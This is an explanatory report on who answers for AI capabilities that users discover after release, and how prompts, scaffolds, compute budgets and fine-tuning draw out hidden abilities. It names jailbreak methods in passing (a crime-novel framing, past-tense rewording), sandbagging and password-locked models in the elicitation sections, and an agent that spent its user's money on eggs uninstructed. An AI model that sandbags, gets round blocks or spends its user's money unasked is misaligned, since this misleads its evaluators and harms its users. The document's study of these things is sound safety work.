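# Who answers for capabilities that users discover after an AI model is released

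## What it means to answer for a capability found after release

Companies test an artificial intelligence (AI) model before they release it, but far more people then use it, for purposes the testers never tried. Some find that it can do more than the tests showed, and others get it to do something its makers had tried to block. Many of these discoveries are useful, but some let one person harm another. Someone then has to decide who should have prevented the harm, who must put it right and who pays. The law has not settled these questions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harm from AI, partly because several parties share the responsibility and a victim can rarely trace the harm to a particular design choice.

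### Models and the ways people use them

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns text. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how developers make one. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside it, and they start out more or less random. A learning procedure feeds in the beginning of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over much of the text on the internet. Further training turns the resulting text predictor into a model that can follow instructions, write software or work through a mathematical problem.

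People have to try a model to learn what it can do, because engineers don't program its abilities one by one, as they would the functions of a spreadsheet, and nobody can yet reliably identify them from its weights.

Users can try a model in many ways. The simplest is to change the prompt, which is the text or image they give the model. Fine-tuning is extra training on a chosen set of examples, such as a hospital's X-ray reports, and it changes the model's weights. A scaffold is ordinary software around the model that, without changing its weights, lets it search the web, use a calculator, keep notes, plan a long job or make several attempts. Engineers therefore distinguish a model from a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. One model can be part of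 thousands of systems, and its performance in one may be a poor guide to its performance in another.

Elicitation is the testers' term for getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, lists techniques that include better prompts, outside tools, picking the best of many answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. On this understanding, a capability is something a model can do when used in some feasible way, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. A failed test shows only that the model did not do the task for that tester, with that prompt and those tools.

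What a company can do about a newly discovered capability depends on how it released the model. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or another provider, and users reach it through a website or an interface that lets their own software send requests. The company can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and install a fix for everybody at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them, even to remove the model's refusals. Outside researchers gain a great deal from this, since they can inspect the model directly and look for flaws. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a company cannot undo the release of a model's weights, though it can always open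 a hosted model later. The company also can no longer monitor how people use the model, and its fixes reach only those who choose to install them. As Bengio and colleagues note, websites that distribute models can take copies down. This will stop many casual users, but not someone who has kept a copy.

### The parties

Suppose a company called Halden, the developer, trains a language model and offers it as a hosted model. Postern, a small software firm, pays for access and builds an assistant for letting agents, with a scaffold that reads email, searches the web and keeps going until it has found what the user wants. Postern is a downstream developer. A letting agency that installs the assistant is a deployer, and the clerk who types instructions into it is the user. A former tenant of the agency, who has never heard of Halden or Postern, becomes a third party if somebody's use of the assistant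 harms her. The regulator is a public body with power to set rules, demand information or order changes.

People use these words differently. Bengio and colleagues count as an "AI developer" any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which would include both Postern and Halden. The narrower sense, the organisation that trains and releases the model, is more useful for assigning responsibility because the two firms control different things. One party can also fill several roles. OpenAI trains GPT-5 and runs ChatGPT, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model and asks it questions is both a downstream developer and a user.

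Some parties in such a chain know more than others. Halden knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, and may keep much of that secret. Postern knows its own scaffold, and the agency knows its office and staff. Only the clerk knows what he wants the assistant for, and the former tenant knows none of these things.

### Three kinds of discovery

Some abilities come to light after release because nobody thought to test for them. A developer might test its model on law, medicine and programming, and a piano tuner might later paste in string-by-string readings from a tuning app and find that the model can tell a cracked soundboard from a loose pin. The developer had no test of piano repair and probably no reason to create one. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a standing limit of testing before release, because people put general-purpose models to so many uses that no set of tests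 can cover every way they might go wrong.

In other cases the developer did test for the ability but underestimated it. For example, a developer might plant 100 errors in sets of company accounts and ask the model to find them, allowing one attempt at each set and no spreadsheet. The model finds 12. After release, an accounting firm gives the same model a spreadsheet program and lets it check its work ten times, and it finds 70. The difference of 58 errors is an elicitation gap. Careless testing can produce such a gap, and the AI Security Institute developed its protocol partly to avoid that. Even careful testing can leave a gap because, as Ramakrishnan points out, the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities may become evident only after release. Experiments have also found some evidence of models performing below their ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

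The developer may instead have known about the ability and blocked it. For example, a developer finds in testing that its model can write a convincing letter in a bank's name, so it trains the model to refuse and adds a filter. A user then gets the letter by asking for it as a prop in a crime novel. This is a jailbreak, in which the user discovers a way past the block rather than the ability itself. Jailbreaks can be simple. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

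These differences affect what we can fairly expect of the developer. With the piano tuner's find, the question is whether a sensible developer would have looked for that ability at all. They surely wouldn't have tested for piano repair, but perhaps would have tested for something close to an obvious danger. With the accounts, the question is whether the developer looked hard enough. With the letter, the developer cannot claim to be surprised by what the model can do, so the questions are how strong the block was and whether to release the model at all when blocks are known to fail.

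Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether someone found a capability or created it. A few hundred examples may bring out something the model could nearly do already, while a few million may teach it something new, in which case the person who supplied them has created an ability more than found one. There is no obvious line between the two cases, but where a court drew one could greatly affect who is held responsible.

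In all these cases a person wanted a result and worked out how to get it. Harm that nobody asked the model to do is a different problem. Bengio and colleagues separate a model's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, how it tends to behave. Ramakrishnan cites a journalist's account of OpenAI's Operator agent, which spent 31 dollars of its user's money on eggs without an instruction that warranted it. Such an agent is ordinarily able to place orders, and the fault was that it placed one uninvited. When a user discovers a capability, someone in the chain has always asked for the result, and that person's choice has to be weighed against the choices of the firms that supplied the means. Both problems can occur in one incident, as when a user finds a scaffold that lets an agent work alone for hours and the agent then does something the user never wanted.

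### Paying, preventing, warning, repairing and being punished

To "answer for" a discovered capability can mean compensating the person it harmed, preventing the harm, warning others about it, repairing the product, or being punished. People who agree that a developer "is responsible" may be thinking of different items on this list.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the senses of "responsibility" using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means only that an actor was a cause of what happened. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, including prevention, warning and repair. Legal liability means exposure to a sanction after the event, either compensation or punishment. Moral responsibility concerns whether an actor chose to do something, could have foreseen the result, and deserves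 blame for it. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, also counts being subject to a legal order as legal liability, so a neglected duty can become a liability if a court or regulator orders a firm to repair its product. The 2023 paper assigns legal and moral responsibility only to people and organisations, because an AI system is not a legal person and does not choose its acts.

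The letting agency example can show how these duties differ. The clerk discovers that if he gives the assistant a few of a former tenant's old emails, it will search until it finds her new home address. He describes the trick on a forum for letting agents. A reader reports it to Halden, which files the message and does nothing for three weeks. The clerk then uses the address to stalk the woman.

Causation does very little to settle who answers for a capability found after release. Porter and colleagues suggest that something counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. By that test, Halden's model, Postern's search loop, the clerk's instruction and the agency's decision to install the assistant all count as causes.

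Punishment is the easiest to assign. Criminal liability generally requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, and in this case only the clerk meets both requirements.

Compensation is harder. The clerk owes it but may have no money. The woman has no contract with Halden or Postern, and contracts seldom protect outsiders, so she would have to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs. Her claim would most probably be in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to Porter and colleagues, she would need to show that Halden owed her a duty of care, that its three weeks of inaction breached that duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the duty covers that sort of harm. Each is open to argument. Under strict liability, which applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, she would have to prove causation but not carelessness.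 The agency might have to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself, because the law sometimes makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs.

Postern is the most natural party to fix the problem, since it can change its scaffold so that the assistant stops looking for private addresses. Halden should warn the other firms that have built on the same model, because their products may well have the same ability and only Halden knows who they all are. Several parties should work to prevent the next case. Halden can add the search for private addresses to its tests, and the agency can supervise what its staff do with the assistant. The regulator owes the woman no compensation on these facts, but it might have a duty to warn the public or order Halden to act.

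The duties would be different if one fact changed. If Halden had released the weights openly, it could still publish a warning, but it could not repair the copies already in use or find out who held them. If nobody had reported the trick, Halden would have had nothing to pass on, and the case against it would rest on whether it should have tested for the ability before release. If the clerk had given the address in good faith to a caller who claimed to be the woman's brother, the clerk would still be the person nearest to the harm and perhaps the easiest to sue. Porter and colleagues call someone in that position a "liability sink", a person at the end of a long chain who takes the blame for decisions that others made further up.

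The duties can also conflict. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of paying damages may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. A rule that made Halden pay for every ability it had known about would give it a reason to avoid learning about them, even though the public depends on it to look for them.

Medicine has long had a version of this problem. Doctors in the United States may generally prescribe an approved drug for a disease, at a dose or in a form that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, as the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* reports that such off-label use accounts for more than half of all drug use in cancer treatment. Like a model, a drug is tested for some purposes before it reaches the public, and other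 people then find further uses for it. But drugs already have a long record of how the law divided the duties and what happened to the patients.

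## How prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets change what a model can do

The accounting firm in the earlier example used a spreadsheet program and repeated checks to get far more out of a model than its developer had. The four main ways for a user to do this are to write a better prompt, build a scaffold, use more computing power on the task (in one long run or many separate attempts), and fine-tune the model.

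*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, as a French dictionary would for a model that has to translate French words. A tester can show that a model possesses a capability with one good prompt, but can't show that the model lacks it, because that would require ruling out every prompt anyone might write. The definition also leaves out capabilities that only fine-tuning could bring out, which matter a great deal once people can download the weights.

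Readers need to know the prompt, tools and budget behind a failed test, but published results often leave them out. Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working before they answer. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, found that only 21.2% of the full articles on such models disclosed whether the mode was on. When one of the other articles reports that AI cannot do a job, readers don't know whether the researchers had switched off the feature most likely to help.

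### Prompting

A new prompt only adds text, but it can change a model's answer because the model computes each next word from all the text before it, including its own output. If the accountants ask the model to list every invoice total before comparing the totals with the ledger, it can refer back to the list as it makes the comparison. People discovered early on that asking language models to work step by step in this way can help. A couple of solved examples can help too, by showing the model what a good answer looks like. Irrelevant details can do harm. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

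The wording of a prompt alone can change a model's score substantially. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tested the same undergraduate thermodynamics questions in 17 different wordings. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, while chance variation between runs was only about 3 points. A tester who used only the worst wording would have measured accuracy a third lower than with the best.

In the same experiment, some very short prompts did about as well as several elaborate ones. The researchers concluded that wording mostly affects how consistent and well presented the answers are, and does little for deeper gaps in scientific reasoning. A prompt also can't run a calculation or check a fact on the web, so the model needs software around it to do those things.

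### Scaffolds

A scaffold, which engineers often call a harness, controls what the model sees, how its actions are carried out and when the job ends, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, perhaps to open a file, and the scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the text the model sees. This loop repeats until the model indicates that the job is finished or the scaffold stops it. The model can therefore run a program it has written, read the error message and correct the mistake, whereas without a scaffold it would have to get the program right without testing it.

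Sometimes a tool lets the model avoid the hard part of a task. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents real software faults to repair. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub 71% of the time. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access, which was right for a test of programming, but an ordinary user who wanted the fault repaired would have been happy with the published repair.

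How much does the choice of scaffold matter? Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried to measure it on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace put five models (three from Anthropic, one from Google and one from OpenAI) through 139 questions from the first two of GAIA's three levels of difficulty. Each model worked in three scaffolds:

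- ReAct, in which the model alternates between planning and acting.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the model takes three roles: one divides up the job, one does the pieces and one reviews them.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out.

The design called for 6,255 runs, with three attempts at each question, and 5,907 finished. The largest difference between scaffolds for a single model was 28 percentage points, on the Level 2 questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart on the same level. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap at Level 2.

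The 28-point gap may reflect differences in tools as well as in how the scaffolds organised the work, because ReAct had a full web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Most of the missing runs came from a software fault that affected Anthropic's models, mainly in the two planning scaffolds. Starace gets 28 points by leaving out the affected runs, which could exaggerate the gap if the fault occurred mostly on hard questions. Counting them as wrong answers gives 14 points. Starace also switched reasoning mode off for every model because its cost was unpredictable. Many users would leave it on, and a model that already plans while reasoning may need a planning scaffold less.

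Liu and Han found much smaller effects. They ran seven models through three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same one. No scaffold was best overall, but there were differences with particular models. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model and led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. The deficit with the Qwen model coincided with answers being cut off at a length limit.

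These results are compatible with Starace's. All three coding scaffolds were finished products that already let a model run code and see the result. That ability probably accounts for most of the gain, and redesigning a scaffold that already has it adds little on average. Liu and Han cite an experiment by other researchers in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. The average is little reassurance to a developer worried about a dangerous ability, since a user needs only one combination that works.

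Scaffolds also affect the price of completing a task. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks with two models. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the amount of text the models processed per solved task varied about 40-fold. Someone who finds the cheap scaffold makes an existing ability affordable to many more people, even if they haven't discovered a new one. Vats and Golev also found that users paid for some turns in which the model neither changed a file nor issued a new command.

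### Longer runs

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The token budget caps how many tokens a model may use on one attempt. With a larger budget, an agent can read more files, abandon a bad idea and try another. The model can hold only a limited amount of text at a time, so during a long attempt the scaffold has to replace the older text with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

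To save money, testers cap the number of tokens a model can use. For a long time the caps had little effect on results, because models soon got stuck and extra tokens didn't help. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular checked whether this was still true of hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, the testers would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models.

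A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon. Testers record how long a skilled person needs for each task, and then fit a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate, in this case 80%. It is a measure of difficulty in human hours, and the model may take much more or less time than that. For the leading models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. (AISI's March study used a 50% success rate, so horizons from the two studies aren't directly comparable.)

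The horizon changes so much because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

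The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the full paper, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models budgets well above the usual ones on five tests outside hacking. This is what the extra tokens bought, averaged over the models:

| Test | Kind of work | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
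| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two gains of nearly 12 points varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small because testers already allow large budgets there. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens did improve performance by about 25%.

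On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, even though that budget is tiny. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent trying to break into a system can tell at once whether it has succeeded, but a model giving medical advice gets no such feedback. McFadyen and colleagues used only one simple scaffold, so models might still improve over a longer run with a better one.

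Even when extra tokens help, they help less and less. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) let four agents work on open-ended problems with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, and several at first improved faster than they would have by repeatedly starting over and keeping the best result, but by the largest budgets all four had fallen behind that standard. On one packing puzzle, three medium-length sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones with the same total number of tokens. The best human contestants in programming competitions, by contrast, kept improving for days.

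### Repeated attempts

Starting afresh has its own arithmetic. If a model succeeds on one attempt with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts, a user who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). A developer who made ten attempts in testing would have had only about an 18% chance of seeing a success.

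The formula applies only when attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Imagine a model that always solves 2 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 98. Its average success rate is 2%, but after 100 attempts at every task it has still solved only 2 of them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that conditions shared between attempts, such as the same prompt template or the same hard task, can never raise P above the formula's value and will usually lower it. *UpSkill* (2026) offers a rough correction. If the outcomes of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, then k attempts are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, those 100 attempts are equivalent to about nine, and the 87% drops to about 17%.

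The error can be large. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) discusses a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt. The formula predicts 98.6% within three attempts, but the agent reached only 81.2%. It made the attempts one after another in the same context, so the text of each failure remained and could mislead it on the next attempt. Some tasks also remain unsolved after repeated fresh attempts. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a test built from 280 long chains of coding requests, allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the share of chains completed by 12 to 30 percentage points, but every model failed 19 of the chains on every attempt.

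The user also has to recognise the success. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a model that has since been far surpassed on a set of software faults, using automatic tests to pick out the repairs that worked. It solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. On a set of mathematics problems with no such checker, a smaller model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.44% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose among the answers by majority vote or with a second model as judge, the share they got right rose at most from 40.5% to 41.41% over the same increase in attempts.

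HealthBench has the same difficulty. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a budget among ten separate attempts, the share of conversations with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. The markers could identify that answer because they had criteria written by doctors, but a patient with ten conflicting answers could not tell which one was good. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful for tasks with a clear signal of success, such as breaking into a computer.

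### Fine-tuning

Unlike the other routes, fine-tuning has effects that remain when the user goes back to an ordinary prompt. The user can supply examples of good answers, or let the model try and reward its better attempts, which is called reinforcement learning. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a model's success over many tries before further training neither predicts nor limits what it could do afterwards.

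Researchers can't easily measure how well fine-tuning and other methods bring out a model's hidden abilities, because they don't know what is hidden. One solution is to hide an ability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used.

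*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared fine-tuning with other ways of recovering a model's hidden abilities. The researchers used password-locked models and a tougher kind made with circuit-breaking, a technique that alters the model's internal processing as well as its answers when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, could not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the tougher models. Combining methods seemed to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester can do it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, have since found a form of steering that matches fine-tuning on password-locked models, though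 not on circuit-broken ones.

A planted ability is only a stand-in for a natural one, because the researchers knew it was there and could measure how much of it they had recovered. A tester who fine-tunes an ordinary model learns little from failure, and success may mean that the training taught the model something new. Fine-tuning also requires good examples, or at least a way to recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that it may become unreliable if models' hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples. Still, the experiments give developers good reason not to rely on prompts alone, especially before releasing weights that anyone can fine-tune.

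### What a developer could have found before release

Much of this is cheap to check. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run in the March study cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, a developer could try 100 hacking tasks ten times each for about $10,000. A company would be hard to excuse if it missed a dangerous ability because it had stopped the runs at 2.5 million tokens.

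If the developer also tests ten prompts in each of three scaffolds, the 30 combinations raise the computing cost from 10,000 dollars to 300,000. Building the tests and tuning the scaffolds adds to that. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for just two models. A large developer can afford all this for a handful of serious dangers, but not for every use of a general-purpose model.

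The developer of an open-weight model can also fine-tune it before release to see how dangerous users could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe doing this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it remained less capable than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. That result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The test covered only two dangers and one team's training methods, but those dangers worried the company most, and the team looked for them as a determined user might.

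Rare successes are much harder to find. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in 1,000 attempts on average. A developer who tries the task 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing a success. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 attempts, which would cost about $30,000 for that one task at AISI's average price. If 10,000 people each try it once after release, at least one will almost certainly succeed, even if the developer tested carefully and no user did anything unusual.

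However much a developer spends on testing, it cannot discover some capabilities before release because they depend on tools or techniques that don't exist yet. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made this point about an earlier generation of models in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Using published results for techniques such as web browsing and step-by-step prompting, they estimated how much more training computing would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques at the time, it was more than five times as much, while the fine-tuning that some of them required typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They advised developers to keep a safety buffer by introducing protective measures while a model still tests somewhat below the dangerous level. But they could not say how much a model might improve when users combined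 several techniques, so developers have to guess how large the buffer should be.

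## Abilities that users found after release

In July 2020, players of a text adventure game got a language model to do arithmetic that it had mostly failed in its developer's tests. Users have since got unexpected results from released models in medicine and computer security, and some have used models to hurt people.

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to selected outside users in June 2020. The company's paper on the model had reported that it got most simple multiplication problems wrong. Within weeks, some of those users and players of AI Dungeon, a game in which GPT-3 wrote the story, found a way around this weakness. According to the essayist Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, they set up a fictional conversation with a character and had the character work through the problem one step at a time.

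Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of an article in *The Atlantic*, reports that some of these players were on the web forum 4chan. It also credits a young computer enthusiast, Zach Robertson, with an early post about breaking problems into steps for GPT-3. Robertson had used two copies of the model to add up a list of numbers, one to pick out the next number and the other to keep the running total. A reader who pasted the opening question into the game got a useless answer.

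Gwern offers a simple mathematical model of why writing out the steps would help. If a problem has five steps and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole problem right only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). At 99% per step, it gets the whole problem right about 95% of the time. Breaking the work into smaller, more explicit steps raises the overall success rate by making each step easier to get right.

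Two years later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by putting eight worked examples in front of each question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised GPT-3's score from 15.6% to 46.9% and that of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised GPT-3's score from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set. Both experiments used a later GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so the results don't show exactly what the players' 2020 version could do.

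Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps themselves improved the answers. Having a model print a row of dots before its answer didn't help, and neither did having it explain itself afterwards. Results could also depend heavily on who wrote the prompt. Two of the researchers tried and failed to write one that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. Without the third, the team might have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

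People still disagree about whether the laboratories already knew that asking a model for worked steps could improve its mathematics. Some researchers say that the technique is an obvious one to try, that people inside the laboratories had often discussed it, and that it caught on once models were good enough to benefit. Others trace it to AI Dungeon and say that only a small circle knew of it for a few years. The idea of having a model write out its reasoning is older than GPT-3, since Wei and colleagues cite work from 2017 that trained models to do so. But AI Dungeon players showed that an existing model could do it without further training, which OpenAI's published arithmetic scores did not indicate.

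The technique seems to have harmed nobody, and it has benefited almost everyone who uses these models. Developers also adopted it. Gwern writes that by 2023, training models on worked steps had become standard, and the reasoning modes of current models developed from it.

### Doctors using GPT-4

Changing how people work with a model can matter as much as changing the prompt. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published its scores on professional and academic exams. Those scores gave little indication of what would happen when a doctor used GPT-4 to reach a diagnosis.

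Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, compares two trials that tested this. In the first, from 2024, researchers gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources, then scored both groups on their diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so the doctors who had access to it were evidently not getting the benefit of what it could do.

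The second trial used the same written cases and scoring, but its researchers changed how doctors and the model worked together. The doctor and the model each assessed the case separately, and the model then synthesized the two assessments. Doctors who worked this way scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the workflow, since the model was the same.

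This result is solid but limited. The doctors worked on written cases, so these trials don't show whether patients would do better. The redesigned teams may also have left some of the model's ability unused. If the control groups in the two trials scored about the same, GPT-4 alone had reached around 90%.

OpenAI probably could not have found this improvement by testing its model more, because it came from rearranging other people's work. OpenAI also had no fault in the model to fix. A hospital that adopted such a workflow would control the arrangement that produced the improvement, and would be the natural party to check that it worked on its own patients.

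### A flaw in the Linux kernel

OpenAI released o3, a model with a reasoning mode, in mid-April 2025, according to the security firm Upwind. Within about five weeks, a security researcher had used it to find a previously unknown flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Tech Monitor reports that the flaw was officially confirmed on 20 May.

The researcher, Sean Heelan, writes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) that he was testing whether o3 could find a flaw he had already found by hand, not looking for a new one. The known flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. It was a "use-after-free", in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. Attackers can sometimes exploit such a mistake to take over a machine.

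Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and a short explanation of ksmbd, and asked it to look for use-after-free flaws. He ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, found nothing wrong in 66 and gave false alarms in 28. (These are his published figures, although they add up to 102.) Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and its predecessor never did.

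Heelan then tried a larger extract, of about 12,000 lines. This time o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But in the other reports he came across a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user off. o3 had found it without a scaffold. From its report, Heelan also realised that his own proposed repair for the first flaw was inadequate.

OpenAI had tested o3 on more than 100 public hacking challenges and two simulated computer networks, according to its safety report. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 completed 59% of the professional-level ones. It couldn't complete either network attack unless the testers gave it part of the solution code. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "High" threshold for cyber risk, but cautioned that a better scaffold or better elicitation could raise the results substantially. The security firm Irregular also tested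 o3's offensive abilities and saw some strategic planning.

OpenAI's testers had given o3 much more equipment than Heelan did, including a Linux machine loaded with hacking tools. Heelan got his result by giving it real code to examine, rather than challenges with known solutions. He understood the code well enough to choose the right part, name the kind of flaw and judge the answers. He estimated that there was about one useful report for every 50 useless ones.

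A reader of Heelan's post argued that Heelan himself had made the discovery while sorting through false alarms, and that the new flaw was unsurprising because it resembled the old one. This is partly right. Both flaws involve the same piece of memory, and without an expert reader, o3's report would have been one more doubtful result among many. But Heelan had been auditing this code by hand and had missed the flaw until o3 described it.

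Linux users benefited because Heelan reported the flaw and programmers fixed it. Someone equally skilled but with worse intentions could have kept it secret. OpenAI's later models improved quickly at this kind of work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI then warned that some coming models might reach "High", the level at which they could eventually help people develop attacks on unknown flaws.

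### Repeating the Mythos findings with older models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted it to a limited group of organisations because it was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two security companies soon argued that publicly available models could do much of the same analysis. If they were right, much of the ability Anthropic was holding back had already been available to the public for months without most people noticing.

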